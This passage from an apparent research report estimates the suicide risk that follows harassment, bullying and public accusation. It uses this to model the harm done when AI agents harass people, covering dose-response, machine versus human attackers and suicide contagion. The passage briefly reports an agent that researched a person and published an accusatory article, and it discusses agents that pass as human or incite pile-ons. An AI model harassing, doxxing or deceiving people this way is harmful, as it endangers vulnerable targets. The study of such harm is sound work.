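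Maurya and colleagues conclude that the harm persists, but the second figure is weak evidence for that. The figure may be somewhat too low, because they adjusted for depression and suicidal thoughts at the first interview, which the harassment could already have caused. Even so, the result is compatible with a large effect that fades. The second interview asked only about the past year, so it would have missed suicidal thoughts in the first 12 months after the harassment, which is the period the formula covers.

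### Comparing twins

Vulnerability to bullying and to suicidal thoughts may also run in families. According to *Concurrent and Longitudinal Contribution of Exposure to Bullying in Childhood*, genetic influences account for up to two thirds of the variation in who experiences bullying. For example, an anxious child may attract bullies and also have a higher risk of suicidal thoughts later, even without being bullied.

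Identical twins have the same genes and usually grow up in the same home. If harassment itself raises the risk, the twin who suffers more of it should have more suicidal thoughts than the other. *Adolescent Victimization and Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors* (Baldwin, Arseneault and colleagues, 2019) tested this in 2,232 British twins. It counted how many of seven kinds of severe victimisation each twin had suffered between the ages of 12 and 18, including cyberbullying, crime and abuse at home. The odds ratios below are for each additional kind of victimisation. Those in the last column are adjusted for the twins' shared family background and for differences between them before age 12, such as self-harm and personality.

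| Outcome | All participants | After accounting for earlier vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 2.40 | 1.45 (1.10 to 1.91) |
| Self-harm | 2.38 | 1.50 (1.18 to 1.91) |
| Suicide attempt | 3.14 | 1.28 (0.83 to 1.98) |

This is the best evidence that simple comparisons exaggerate the effect. But only 79 participants had attempted suicide, and the interval runs from a slight reduction to almost a doubling, so the evidence does not rule out an effect of victimisation on attempts.

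Twin comparisons can also underestimate an effect. A bullied child's twin may be distressed by the bullying too, which reduces the difference between them. Errors in measuring victimisation also lower the estimate more when the two people being compared are already very similar. Such errors were probably common here, because the twins' accounts agreed only modestly with those of their co-twins and parents (correlations of 0.38 and 0.34).

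People who feel suicidal may remember or report more hostility, so Baldwin and colleagues checked for bias in the twins' self-reports by also using reports from their co-twins and parents. Before the adjustments, the odds ratio for suicide attempts was 3.14 with the twins' own reports of victimisation, 2.73 with their co-twins' and 2.08 with their parents'. Biased memories may therefore explain some of the association, but probably not all of it.

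The study could not establish the order of events, because its questions about victimisation and suicidal behaviour covered the same six years. *Do natural experiments have an important future*, a review of such methods, describes an American study that followed 145 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had been bullied as a child. The twin study found a link between bullying and suicidal thoughts in young adulthood that genes could not explain. This makes it fairly likely that bullying has some causal effect on suicidal thoughts.

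### Laws against bullying

Nikolaou (2017), in *Does cyberbullying impact youth suicidal behaviors?*, estimates that cyberbullying raises the share of high school students with suicidal thoughts by 14.5 percentage points and the share who attempt suicide by 8.7 points. The estimates rely on American states having passed laws against cyberbullying at different times. A new law may change how much bullying there is, but it does not depend on how vulnerable a particular student already was.

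We can convert Nikolaou's estimates into rough relative risks. John and colleagues found that 12.6% of young people had experienced cyberbullying, and in CDC's 2023 school survey 20.4% of students had seriously considered suicide and 9.5% had attempted it. If cyberbullying raises these rates by 14.5 and 8.7 percentage points, as Nikolaou estimates, the rates among students who weren't cyberbullied are about 18.6% and 8.4%. The relative risks are then (18.6 + 14.5) / 18.6, or about 1.8, for suicidal thoughts and (8.4 + 8.7) / 8.4, or about 2.0, for attempts.

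The method works only if the laws affect suicidal behaviour through cyberbullying alone. A state that passes such a law may also pay for more school counsellors or crack down on bullying in classrooms. The estimated effect of cyberbullying would then include harm that had other causes.

*Anti-Bullying Laws and Suicidal Behaviors Among Teenagers* (2022) compared changes in states that passed broader anti-bullying laws with changes in states that did not. Bullying, depression and suicidal thoughts fell after the laws passed. According to the study's abstract, the suicide rate among girls aged 14 to 18 fell by 13–16%.

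That drop seems too large to come only from less bullying. Suppose 25% of girls are bullied and bullying doubles their risk of suicide. Bullying would account for 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%, of suicides among girls, and a law would have to prevent two thirds to four fifths of bullying to reduce suicides by 13–16%. Either bullying more than doubles the risk of suicide or the laws also helped in other ways. The study is good evidence that policy can save lives, but it does not provide a relative risk for the formula.

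### Adults and deaths

The best evidence about adults comes from Scandinavia, where researchers can link survey answers to later hospital and death records. *Workplace bullying and risk of suicide and suicide attempts* (Conway, Erlangsen and colleagues, 2022) followed 98,330 people in Denmark this way for an average of 7.3 years. Of these, 10.4% reported being bullied at work. The hazard ratios below compare how quickly outcomes occurred in people who reported bullying and people who didn't. Because these outcomes are rare, the hazard ratios are almost the same as relative risks.

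| Outcome | Cases among bullied people | Cases among others | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | 25 | 124 | 1.65 (1.09 to 2.50) |
| Death by suicide | 8 | 31 | 2.08 (0.82 to 5.27) |

These figures are adjusted for age, sex, marital status, socioeconomic status and diagnosed mental disorders. The researchers asked about bullying before the outcomes occurred and did not have to rely on people's memories of suicide attempts. But only eight bullied people died, so the results are consistent with anything from a slight reduction in the risk of death to a fivefold increase.

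Untreated mental illness could still be a confounder. To account for the whole relative risk (RR) of 1.65, a hidden factor equally related to bullying and to attempts would have to multiply the risk of each by at least about 2.7 (calculated as RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))). Severe untreated depression might do so. However, Conway and colleagues found a similar result for suicidal behaviour when they adjusted for psychiatric prescriptions instead of diagnoses, even though seven times as many participants had a prescription as had a diagnosis.

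Conway and colleagues counted people as bullied even if the bullying happened only "now and then", which probably makes the hazard ratio too low for severe harassment. They also counted only suicide attempts that led to contact with a hospital. Among people who were not bullied, the yearly rate of such attempts was about 19 per 100,000, roughly one-thirtieth of the rate in the German survey, so a developer should not take a baseline from this study.

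The association was much stronger among men (hazard ratio 2.92 for suicidal behaviour) than among women (1.12). But among the American children Nagata and colleagues followed, the link was statistically significant only in girls. It seems best to use the same relative risk for both sexes until there is more evidence.

*Employment and working conditions and risk of suicidal behaviors* (Magnusson Hanson, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that followed workers over time. It reports a relative risk of 1.78 (1.16 to 2.73) for suicide after workplace bullying, based on the Danish study and a larger one from Sweden, Finland and Denmark. For suicide attempts, it cites an earlier meta-analysis that found 1.33 (1.09 to 1.62). The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for attempts and no better for suicide.

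The review also includes a Swedish study of 85,205 workers, which found that sexual harassment at work was associated with 2.82 times the risk of suicide (1.49 to 5.34). Job loss had a relative risk of 2.27 (1.12 to 4.61), with moderate certainty. If an agent sends an accusation to the target's employer, the target could lose their job, and the figures for bullying would then probably underestimate the risk.

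### Stalking and accusations of crime

Stalking may resemble harassment that an AI agent is ordered to carry out more closely than workplace bullying does, since an agent can keep contacting someone wherever they go. *The Impact of Stalking and Its Predictors* summarises studies in which 44–88% of victims reported anxiety and 26–35% reported depression. Many of these victims came from clinics or the criminal justice system, where the worst cases are more common. The percentages do not give a relative risk without similar figures for people who were not stalked, and they measure anxiety and depression rather than suicide attempts.

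The evidence about accusations is also indirect. *Suicide and community justice* cites a study in which men on probation in England and Wales had nine times the suicide rate of the general population. It also reports a higher risk among people who had received a police caution or were on bail as suspects. *Risk factors for suicide in prisons* found that the odds of suicide were 3.6 times as high for prisoners held before trial as for other prisoners.

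Using 3.6 or nine as the relative risk for a false accusation by an agent would be a mistake, because people in contact with the criminal justice system have high rates of addiction, mental illness and poverty, and prisoners awaiting trial have often just lost their freedom. McCarthy, Chaplin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-harm and suicide risk amongst attendees at five lower courts in London* that there has been little research on suicide risk even among defendants in court. A public accusation of a serious crime could well be more dangerous than ordinary bullying, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

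### Counting deaths among known victims

The UK study *Children and young people who die by suicide* examined all suicides by people under 20 over three years, almost 600 deaths. Bullying appeared in the records alongside bereavement, abuse, family mental illness, academic pressure and physical illness. *Online harms?*, a similar British study, explains that when an official investigation mentions such an experience, somebody thought it was relevant to the death, but it may not have caused it.

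Studies like these cannot give a relative risk, because they include only people who died. Suppose the records mention bullying in 25% of deaths. If 25% of all young people have experienced bullying, bullying is not associated with suicide. If only 12.6% have, the odds ratio is about 2.3.

In sextortion, someone threatens to share intimate images of a person unless that person pays or sends more images. Police may publish the number of reported victims and the number of suicides they have linked to the crime. Dividing the suicides by the victims does not reliably give the risk of death, or even an upper or lower limit on it.

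Suppose, with invented numbers, that police know of 10,000 victims and 20 deaths. The ratio of deaths to victims is 0.2%. If only one victim in 20 reports the crime, there were actually 200,000 victims, and the ratio falls to 0.01%. But investigators may also miss deaths, for example because the victim told nobody and deleted the messages. If they find only one death in five, the true number is 100, and the ratio rises to 0.05%. If instead half of all victims report the crime, and investigators still find only one death in five, the ratio is 0.5%, higher than the original 0.2%.

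Some of these young people would have died by suicide even without the crime. At the adolescent suicide rate of about 0.007% a year, we would expect about 14 deaths a year among 200,000 victims. The ratio of known deaths to reported victims could therefore be higher or lower than the risk that sextortion adds. Even a perfect count would apply only to sextortion, which involves threats and sexual shame that most harassment by agents may not.

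### Relative risks to use

The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence, not statistical intervals. They apply to the 12 months after harassment begins and to the mix of mild and severe harassment covered by the studies.

| Outcome | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Suicide attempt | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Death by suicide | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

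For suicidal thoughts, the central value of 1.7 is close to the most heavily adjusted result from Arnon and colleagues and to the 1.8 implied by Nikolaou's estimates. The high value is about what Nagata and colleagues found a year later. The low value is above 1 because an association remained in both twin studies.

The central value for attempts, 1.5, is between the two estimates for workplace bullying, 1.33 and 1.65, and somewhat above the twin study's result of 1.28. The high value comes from John and colleagues, whose odds ratio probably includes substantial confounding. The low value is 1.0 because the twin study is compatible with no effect. Nikolaou's evidence suggests that a developer whose agents mostly reach teenagers might reasonably use a central value nearer 2, but the twin study is a reason not to go higher.

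The only usable measurements for deaths come from studies of bullied workers, which gave a pooled figure of 1.78. The central value here is lower, to allow for confounding that the studies could not remove. It is the same as the value for attempts, which assumes that harassment affects both equally, though its effect on deaths could be larger or smaller. The high value is slightly above the upper end of the pooled interval.

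In all three rows, researchers have measured an association between harassment by people and the outcome, but estimating how much of it is causal is partly a matter of judgement. It is entirely an assumption that harassment by an agent has the same effect. A target might find abuse from software easier to dismiss, but they might not know that software wrote it, and a false accusation can damage a reputation as much when an agent publishes it as when a person does.

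Applying the same relative risk to people who are already at high risk is also an assumption. Conway and colleagues excluded everyone with a recorded suicide attempt, so their study provides no evidence about the people for whom an increase would matter most. In the earlier example, 5% of targets had a baseline risk of 16% and the rest 0.82%. With a relative risk of 1.5 for everyone, about half of the extra attempts would occur in the high-risk group. If the true relative risk in that group were 2, the total number of extra attempts would be about 50% higher, and if it were 1, the total would be about half as large.

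## How harm changes with the amount and kind of harassment

A relative risk of 1.5 for suicide attempts is an average over people who got a few insults and people who suffered months of abuse. An agent's targets may be far from that average, because people who harass others by hand get bored or run out of time, whereas an agent can send the hundredth message as easily as the first. A developer therefore needs to know the dose-response relation, which is how the risk changes as the amount of harassment increases.

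### Frequency

In *Face-to-face bullying in and outside of schools and cyberbullying*, Ndetei, Mutiso and colleagues (2024) asked students at ten Kenyan secondary schools how often anyone had cyberbullied them in the past six months. The table shows how many of 2,534 students reported all three of suicidal thoughts, a suicide plan and a suicide attempt. A few did not answer the question about frequency.

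| Cyberbullying in the past six months | Students | Thoughts, plan and attempt | Odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2,042 | 8.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Less than once a week | 222 | 16.7% | 2.23 | 1.42 (0.84 to 2.37) |
| More than once a week | 92 | 17.4% | 2.35 | 1.17 (0.54 to 2.38) |
| Almost every day | 57 | 29.8% | 4.74 | 2.50 (1.12 to 5.40) |

The percentages rise with frequency, but the adjusted odds ratio falls from 1.42 to 1.17 before rising to 2.50. Chance can easily explain the dip, because only 16 students in the more-than-weekly group had the outcome and the interval around 1.17 includes 1.42. The dip disappears if we count every student who had attempted suicide, with or without earlier thoughts or a plan. The adjusted odds ratios are then 1.23, 1.29 and 1.85, though none differs significantly from 1.

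The adjustment may also have distorted the estimated effect of frequency, because the model appears to include questions about who did the cyberbullying, such as boys, girls or strangers. A student who is cyberbullied every day will usually report frequent bullying by at least one of these groups, so the model may attribute part of the effect of frequency to the type of attacker.

Another reason for caution is that the survey asked whether students had ever attempted suicide, so some attempts must have happened before the bullying. The results for bullying in school are also strange. About 68% of students said they were bullied there most days, and 13.9% of that group had attempted suicide, compared with 18.3% of students who reported no bullying in school. Bullying surely does not protect students from attempting suicide, so some may have misread the scale, which would affect the cyberbullying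 answers too.

Korean figures also suggest that heavier harassment is worse. *A Social-Ecological Approach to Understanding the Relationship between Cyberbullying Victimization and Suicidal Ideation* (Lee, Chun and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study in which 35% of students who experienced a low level of cyberbullying had suicidal thoughts, compared with 52.4% of those who experienced a high level. Some of this gap probably comes from other differences in the students' lives. In a separate survey of 7,333 students, Lee and colleagues found that the odds ratio linking cyberbullying to suicidal thoughts fell from 1.65 to 1.26 when they also adjusted for family, friends and school.

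Grimland and colleagues compared students by where the bullying happened. In Lithuania, the odds of having attempted suicide were 2.71 times as high among students bullied only online as among students who weren't bullied, 4.85 times as high among those bullied only offline, and 15.61 times as high among those bullied both ways. If each kind of bullying multiplied the odds separately, the odds for both would be about 13 times as high (2.71 × 4.85), which is close to the actual figure.

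The pattern was weaker in China, where only the combination had a significant association (odds ratio 4.22), and in Iran, where no association was significant. *Bullying victimization and suicidal ideation among Chinese adolescents* cites a survey of 14,603 adolescents in which those bullied both at school and online had 3.26 times the odds of suicidal thoughts.

Grimland and colleagues call their result a dose-response effect, but they measured bullying only as yes or no and adjusted only for age and sex. Students bullied in both places probably suffered more incidents and may also have had more trouble at home. The result is still relevant to harassment by agents, because an agent may attack someone whom classmates or colleagues already bully.

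### Three possible curves

Suppose 100 attacks on one person raise their yearly risk of a suicide attempt by one percentage point, from 1% to 2%. The effect of a single attack depends on the shape of the dose-response curve. If the curve is linear, each attack adds 0.01 percentage points. If the curve has a threshold, for example at 50 attacks, the risk stays at 1% until then and rises by the full percentage point afterwards. If the curve levels off, the earliest attacks add most of the risk. For example, d attacks might add d / (d + 1) percentage points, so that one attack adds 0.5 and 100 attacks add about 0.99.

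An agent that makes 1,000 attacks could attack 1,000 people once each or ten people 100 times each. The table gives the expected number of extra suicide attempts.

| Curve | 1,000 people, one attack each | 10 people, 100 attacks each |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0.1 |
| Levelling off | 5 | 0.1 |

All three curves give almost the same risk at 100 attacks, so a study of heavily harassed people could not distinguish them. But when the agent spreads its attacks across many people, their estimates range from no extra suicide attempts to five.

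If the curve is linear, a developer should reduce the total number of attacks in whatever way is easiest. If there is a threshold, a low enough limit on how often an agent can contact one person would prevent all the harm. If the curve levels off, it matters most to stop the first hostile message or post, and a contact limit could increase the harm. Suppose an agent can attack each person only ten times and moves on to new targets until it has made 1,000 attacks. It will reach 100 people instead of ten, and the expected number of extra suicide attempts will rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

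The Kenyan data suggest that the curve levels off, but they don't settle the question. "Less than once a week" means at most about 25 incidents in six months, and "almost every day" means perhaps 150. If the curve were linear, the increase in the less-than-weekly group would be at most a sixth of the increase in the almost-daily group. It was about 40% (8.5 versus 21.6 percentage points). But confounding could produce the same pattern, because students who experience any bullying may already differ from those who experience none.

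The adjusted results fit all three curves. For the less-than-weekly group, a linear curve through the almost-daily result implies an odds ratio of about 1.2, a threshold implies 1.0, and a curve that levels off could give 2.0. All three values are inside the interval of 0.84 to 2.37. A developer should therefore not assume that one attack is harmless, or rely on a contact limit alone.

### Number of attackers

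One agent can post from several accounts, and several agents can attack the same person, so a target may believe that many people are attacking them. In the Kenyan survey, 23.3% of students cyberbullied by a group almost every day reported suicidal thoughts, a plan and an attempt, compared with 8.1% of those never cyberbullied by a group. The adjusted odds ratios were between 1.55 and 1.74 at every frequency, but none was statistically significant.

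The results for face-to-face bullying by a group were a little clearer. Students who experienced it less than once a week had 1.90 times the odds of a suicide attempt (1.17 to 3.05), and those who experienced it most days had 1.68 times the odds (0.97 to 2.85). The odds ratio was no higher for frequent bullying, as we would expect if the curve levels off early. However, groups may also choose different victims or treat them more cruelly, so the survey cannot show that the number of attackers itself matters.

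Agents are usually strangers to their targets. When strangers did the cyberbullying, the adjusted odds ratios were 1.07 if it happened less than once a week and 1.47 at both higher frequencies. These are somewhat lower than the figures for groups, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Publicity, pile-ons and permanence

A target may suffer more from one public post than from many private messages. Fulantelli, Taibi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Cyberbullying and Cyberhate as Two Interlinked Instances of Cyber-Aggression in Adolescence* that repetition by the bully matters less online, because other people can view, like and share the same post many times. They think one humiliating post could destroy a victim's self-esteem. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it suggests that counting an agent's messages can underestimate the harm they cause.

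In a pile-on, many people attack the same person at once, often after a public accusation. Suppose 20,000 people read an agent's accusation and one in 100 sends the target a hostile message. The target gets 200 messages, but the agent's log contains only one post. Fulantelli and colleagues describe a similar process in hate speech, in which the original author incites others, who later do some of the harm. People in a pile-on may continue after the operator has switched the agent off, and some may threaten the target or turn up in person.

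Public shaming can also take away things that protect people, since friends who believe the accusation may stop calling and an employer may dismiss the target. In the review by Magnusson Hanson and colleagues, job loss was associated with a higher risk of suicide than workplace bullying was. The Kenyan results for groups are only a rough guide to public shaming, because a class or a group of friends is much smaller than an online crowd and cannot usually get anyone dismissed from a job.

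An article can also keep doing harm as long as people can find it. The article about Scott Shambaugh stayed online after the agent apologised. If such an article is the first search result for someone's name, any employer, landlord or new acquaintance who looks them up may read it. Fulantelli and colleagues list persistence among the ways the internet makes aggression worse, but do not estimate by how much. A developer should count the time a post stays online as part of the harassment's duration, even if the agent wrote the post in a minute.

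### Threats, private facts and sexual content

Surveys often combine very different kinds of abuse. In the Korean survey, 17.7% of students had experienced cyberbullying in the past year. About 82% of victims reported insults, 30% had private matters widely exposed, 14% were the subject of sexual jokes and 11% received threats. Lee and colleagues combined these into one yes-or-no measure, so their odds ratio mostly reflects insults.

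An average like this can hide a large effect from rarer kinds of harassment. Suppose threats quadruple the risk of a suicide attempt and all other abuse raises it by 50%. If 11% of victims receive threats, the average relative risk is about 1.8. A developer who used 1.8 for an agent that sends threats would underestimate the number of extra attempts by a factor of nearly four.

Exposing private facts is especially relevant to agents because they can easily research a target, as the matplotlib case showed. Publishing a home address also raises the risk of violence by other people.

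The workplace studies linked sexual harassment to a higher risk of suicide than bullying, which is the best indication that sexual abuse is worse. The intervals for the two estimates overlap, so the true difference could be small. Neither estimate is about sexual images, and the Korean survey asked only about sexual jokes. An agent that publishes real or fake sexual images of someone makes sexual shame public and permanent, so using the high end of the range of relative risks seems reasonable for such cases.

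### Whether abuse from a machine hurts less

A target who knows that software wrote an insult may find it easier to dismiss, because software can insult them without anyone disliking them. Researchers have tested a similar idea with ostracism, which means being ignored or excluded. In the game Cyberball, a participant plays catch on a screen with other players, who soon stop throwing them the ball. Scientific American's *The Pain of Exclusion* describes an experiment with 1,486 people from 62 countries. After a few minutes of exclusion, they reported unusually low self-esteem and little sense of belonging, control or meaning in their lives.

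In *How low can you go?*, Zadro and colleagues found that exclusion had a comparable effect when participants were told they were playing against a computer instead of people. *Mobile Health Interventions* reports that this was true even when participants knew the other players were following a script. According to *Facing ostracism*, people also feel excluded when catching the ball costs them money, or when they think the other players belong to the Ku Klux Klan. The initial reaction to exclusion therefore seems to depend very little on whether people have good reason to care.

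A newer experiment, however, found that the effect of exclusion depends on who does the excluding. Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zu asymmetrischen Teamdynamiken in der Mensch-Roboter Kollaboration erschienen* (2026) reports that Arlinghaus, Mambilla and Maier studied how 117 people reacted to exclusion by a co-worker in a manufacturing setting. The co-worker was a human, a humanoid robot or an industrial robot. Exclusion by the human hurt most, and exclusion by the industrial robot hurt least. People took exclusion by a human as a sign of dislike but attributed exclusion by a robot to its programming. An AI agent that writes fluently about a target's character is probably harder to dismiss as a programming fault than a robot arm is.

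Insults are closer to harassment than exclusion is. In *Does it matter who is rude?* (Ludlage, 2026), 104 people chatted for about four minutes with a language model that was either polite or rude. Ludlage told some of them that their partner was human and others that it was a chatbot. Rudeness made people feel worse, but what they had been told about the partner made no significant difference. With only about 26 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two rude conditions. ScienceAlert describes another small experiment, in which 40 people played a strategy game against a robot. Those it insulted scored lower, but there was no human opponent for comparison.

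*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared human partners with artificial ones. People held artificial partners less responsible and saw them as less capable of acting on purpose, which might soften an insult. The review found no significant difference in how pleasant or unpleasant people's feelings were, though the evidence on this was ambiguous. The studies mostly covered ordinary activities such as games and customer service, so they provide little evidence about sustained abuse.

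The same treatment can also affect people differently. *Impact of social exclusion on salivary progesterone and estradiol* used Cyberball with women who had borderline personality disorder, which involves intense emotions and unstable relationships. They felt a greater threat to their basic needs than other women did, even when the other players included them generously, and the gap widened somewhat after exclusion. The average reaction to a machine's insults may therefore be a poor predictor of how the people at highest risk react.

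All these experiments measured feelings shortly after a brief and fairly mild event. None measured suicidal behaviour, and no ethical experiment could expose people to months of threats. At most, the experiments suggest that knowing the attacker is a machine reduces the hurt somewhat without removing it.

### Agents that pass as human or recruit people

Any such reduction applies only if the target knows the harasser is an AI, and most of the products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued had no documented practice of disclosing this. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. An agent that poses as a human could therefore win a target's trust before harassing them, which might hurt more than abuse from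 a stranger.

If 20% of targets know that a machine is attacking them, and knowing this halves their extra risk, the average extra risk falls by 10%, which is far less than the uncertainty in the relative risk. It seems best to lower the estimate for a machine attacker only if the agent clearly identifies itself as a machine in every message and post.

Disclosure helps even less when people join in. A target who learns that software wrote the original accusation still has to deal with the neighbours who believe it and the strangers who send threats. An agent may also make a discussion more hostile without persuading anybody of a particular claim. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024) studied online discussion of the Extinction Rebellion climate protests. People who had interacted with bots later wrote more negative posts than similar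 users who had not. This is only weak evidence about pile-ons, because a negative post about a protest movement is very different from an attack on a person.

### Doses beyond the studied range

The software in the study by Shapira and colleagues prompts an agent 48 times a day. An agent that sent one hostile message each time would send about 8,700 in six months. A Kenyan student cyberbullied almost every day would experience perhaps 150 incidents over the same period. The comparison is rough because the survey counted days rather than messages and its highest answer had no upper limit. Even so, an agent could send far more messages than most students in these surveys likely received.

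Developers should not extend a linear curve to 8,700 messages. A straight line through the adjusted result for the almost-daily group would give an increase of more than 500 percentage points in the probability of the outcome, which is impossible. The curve has to flatten somewhere, partly because people stop reading. A target who blocks an account after ten messages does not receive the other 8,690, so the dose should count only the messages that reach the target. However, blocking doesn't work if the agent opens new accounts, and it doesn't stop messages to the target's family or employer.

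Shambaugh's case was also outside the studied range, but because of its publicity. The agent published only a few posts, which would have counted as low frequency in a survey, but they reached an international audience, which most students in these surveys would never have faced.

Until better data are available, a developer could use a relative risk of 1.0 to 1.5 for suicide attempts after one hostile private message, and 1.5 to 2.5 after daily contact, threats or a widely read accusation. These ranges are judgements. For thousands of messages or an international pile-on, the developer should also try values above 2.5, since none of the surveys rules them out.

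## Suicide contagion and the guidelines for writing about suicide

The last term in the formula, c, is the number of further suicide attempts or deaths that result from each direct one through contagion. Most of the evidence on contagion concerns celebrities, so a developer has to work out what it implies for a private person. Mental health organisations have written guidelines to limit contagion, and developers can build these into agents that write about deaths or receive messages from people in distress.

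### Suicides after news reports

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined 31 studies that compared the number of suicides before and after news reports. Most of the studies used the trend and seasonal pattern in past deaths to predict how many would follow, then compared the prediction with the actual number. The results below come from the studies with a lower risk of bias.

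| What the media reported | What researchers counted | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) |
| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by the same method | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) |
| Anything about suicide | All suicides, for each additional article | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) |

The celebrity studies typically followed deaths for 28 days, and the studies of general reporting for only one day. Suicides rose more after the deaths of entertainers (17%) than after those of other celebrities (8%), perhaps because more people identify with entertainers.

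These designs cannot prove that the reports caused the deaths, because nobody knows which of the people who died had seen them. Another event could have raised suicides in the same month, though this is unlikely to have happened after so many different celebrity deaths. Publication bias is a bigger concern. Studies that found little or no effect seem to be missing from the literature, so 13% may be too high. Three of the 14 celebrity studies also covered the same death, the actor Robin Williams's in 2014, and leaving out two of them lowers the estimated increase to 10%. Some people may also have died only a few months earlier than they otherwise would have. The studies covered two months at most after each death, so they cannot show how much the yearly total rose.

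The size of the effect varies a lot. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a literature review, cites a study of 109 celebrity suicides in Japan that found an immediate rise in suicides of only 4.7%. *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* (Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes, 2018) found 1,841 more suicides than expected in the United States between August and December 2014, an increase of about 11%. (The paper's figure of 9.85% is the excess as a share of actual deaths, not expected deaths.) But *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* (Pitman, Fink and Whitley, 2021) found no significant increase in those countries after Williams's death.

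### A model of contagion

Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, adapted a model of infectious disease to suicide in the United States. Of a population of N people, I have suicidal thoughts. R is the public's memory of people who have died by suicide, which fades with time. The model has two main equations:

rate at which people start having suicidal thoughts through contagion = β × I/N + ε × R/N

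rate at which people with suicidal thoughts die by suicide = γ + τ × R/N

Here β measures the influence of people who have suicidal thoughts. The influence of people who have died is ε on those without suicidal thoughts and τ on those with them. The death rate without contagion is γ.

Shaman and colleagues fitted the model to death records and to calls to the national crisis line, which they used as a measure of suicidal thoughts. After Robin Williams's death, τ tripled, β rose about tenfold and ε rose more than a thousandfold. All three returned to normal after two weeks, but the number of people with suicidal thoughts stayed high for longer. After two celebrity deaths in June 2018, ε and τ rose about half as much.

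These estimates are less precise than they look. News reports about a suicide often include the crisis line's number, so calls can increase even if suicidal thoughts do not. The researchers interpolated weekly deaths from monthly records, so the death data are weak evidence about whether the effect lasted two weeks or four.

The model also assumes that contagion causes 10% of suicides in normal times. This is near the top of the range in a study of young people, in which clusters accounted for 0.8% to 10.3% of suicides. A cluster can have other causes, such as a local factory closing, and contagion can happen without a visible cluster, so the range is only a rough guide to the share of suicides that contagion causes.

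We can turn such a percentage into a value of c. If a fraction f of suicides result from contagion and the total is steady, each suicide leads directly to f others on average. Those lead to f² more, and so on, which adds up to:

c = f / (1 − f)

With f at 10%, c is 0.11, and with f at 0.8%, c is 0.008.

### From a celebrity to a private person

The 13% increase is not a suitable value for c, because it is a percentage of all suicides in a country. About 3,700 people die by suicide in the United States in 28 days, so a 13% increase is about 490 additional deaths after one celebrity's death. A private person's death could not have an effect that large unless the whole country heard about it.

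A better approach is to multiply the number of people who learn of the death or attempt by their baseline risk and by the relative risk minus one. The table below does this with published relative risks, treating each as entirely causal. The numbers of people are invented.

| People who learn of it | Baseline risk | Relative risk | Further outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 adults in the same household | 0.018% (death, one year) | 4 | 0.001 deaths |
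| 20 teenage friends | 2.9% (attempt, one year) | 2.78 | 1.0 attempts |
| 10,000 strangers | 0.00105% (death, 28 days) | 1.13 | 0.014 deaths |
| 10 million strangers | 0.00105% (death, 28 days) | 1.13 | 14 deaths |

The household figure, a more than fourfold risk, comes from Psychiatric News' *Exposure to Suicide Raises Suicide Risk for Other Household Members*. But a household adds little to c within a year, because it has few members and suicide is rare. The risk can last much longer than a year. People who live together also share genes, money troubles and other causes of suicide.

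The figure for friends comes from a study summarised in Psychiatric News' *Social Exposure to Suicide Attempts May Raise Suicide Risk in Youth*. Among 2,098 people aged 13 to 22 who had never attempted suicide, those who knew of a recent attempt in their social network were 2.78 times as likely to report an attempt of their own over the next two years. After adjustment for depression, they were still 2.43 times as likely. But the survey did not measure conflicts or the quality of friendships, which could affect both a young person and their friends.

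A larger review of 65 publications had similar results, according to National Elf Service's *Can You ‘Catch’ Suicide?*. The odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 3.22 times as high among people whose friends had experienced them, and 2.21 times as high among people exposed through peers. There was no significant association for acquaintances. The review rated only seven studies as good. It found no association with suicide deaths, whereas an earlier analysis, Hill, Robinson and colleagues' *Association of suicidal behavior with exposure to suicide and suicide attempt*, did.

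The table's figure of one further attempt among 20 friends cannot be typical. If every attempt led to another, the number of attempts would keep growing, but attempts among American high school students fell between 2023 and 2025. Either much of the association isn't causal or most attempts never become known to 20 friends. A causal relative risk of 1.2 would mean about 0.12 further attempts among the 20 friends.

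Friends may also attempt suicide for the same reason. Suppose an agent attacks every moderator of a forum and two of them attempt suicide. The harassment may have directly caused both attempts. A developer who has already counted both moderators as targets should not count the second attempt again as contagion.

### When contagion can be large

In a school or a small online community, almost everyone may have known the person who died. Shaman and colleagues describe an older model of three local clusters, in which an estimated 15% to 30% of the community was susceptible after the first death. Many of these people stopped being susceptible before acting on any suicidal impulse, presumably because others supported them. Researchers chose these communities because clusters had occurred there, so the percentages are probably too high for an ordinary school.

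Wide coverage could also make c large. Agents that rewrite news for many websites could give a private person's death as much coverage as a celebrity's normally gets. *Age and sex subgroups vulnerable to copycat suicide* describes a South Korean businessman whose death had as large an effect as other celebrities' deaths, possibly because newspapers published more articles about it. This is only one case, and other research has found no imitation after the deaths of business leaders.

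The review by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues does not show that general reporting on suicide is safe. In a country with ten suicides a day, the interval for one additional article runs from 0.03 fewer deaths to 0.08 more on the following day. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of articles, 100 automated articles could mean anything from three fewer deaths to eight more. The studies also counted all kinds of articles together, so the effects of harmful and helpful ones may have cancelled out.

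Readers will probably react less strongly to a stranger's death than fans do to a celebrity's. But a person facing a similar accusation might identify closely with a target who died.

The ranges below are judgements and apply to both attempts and deaths.

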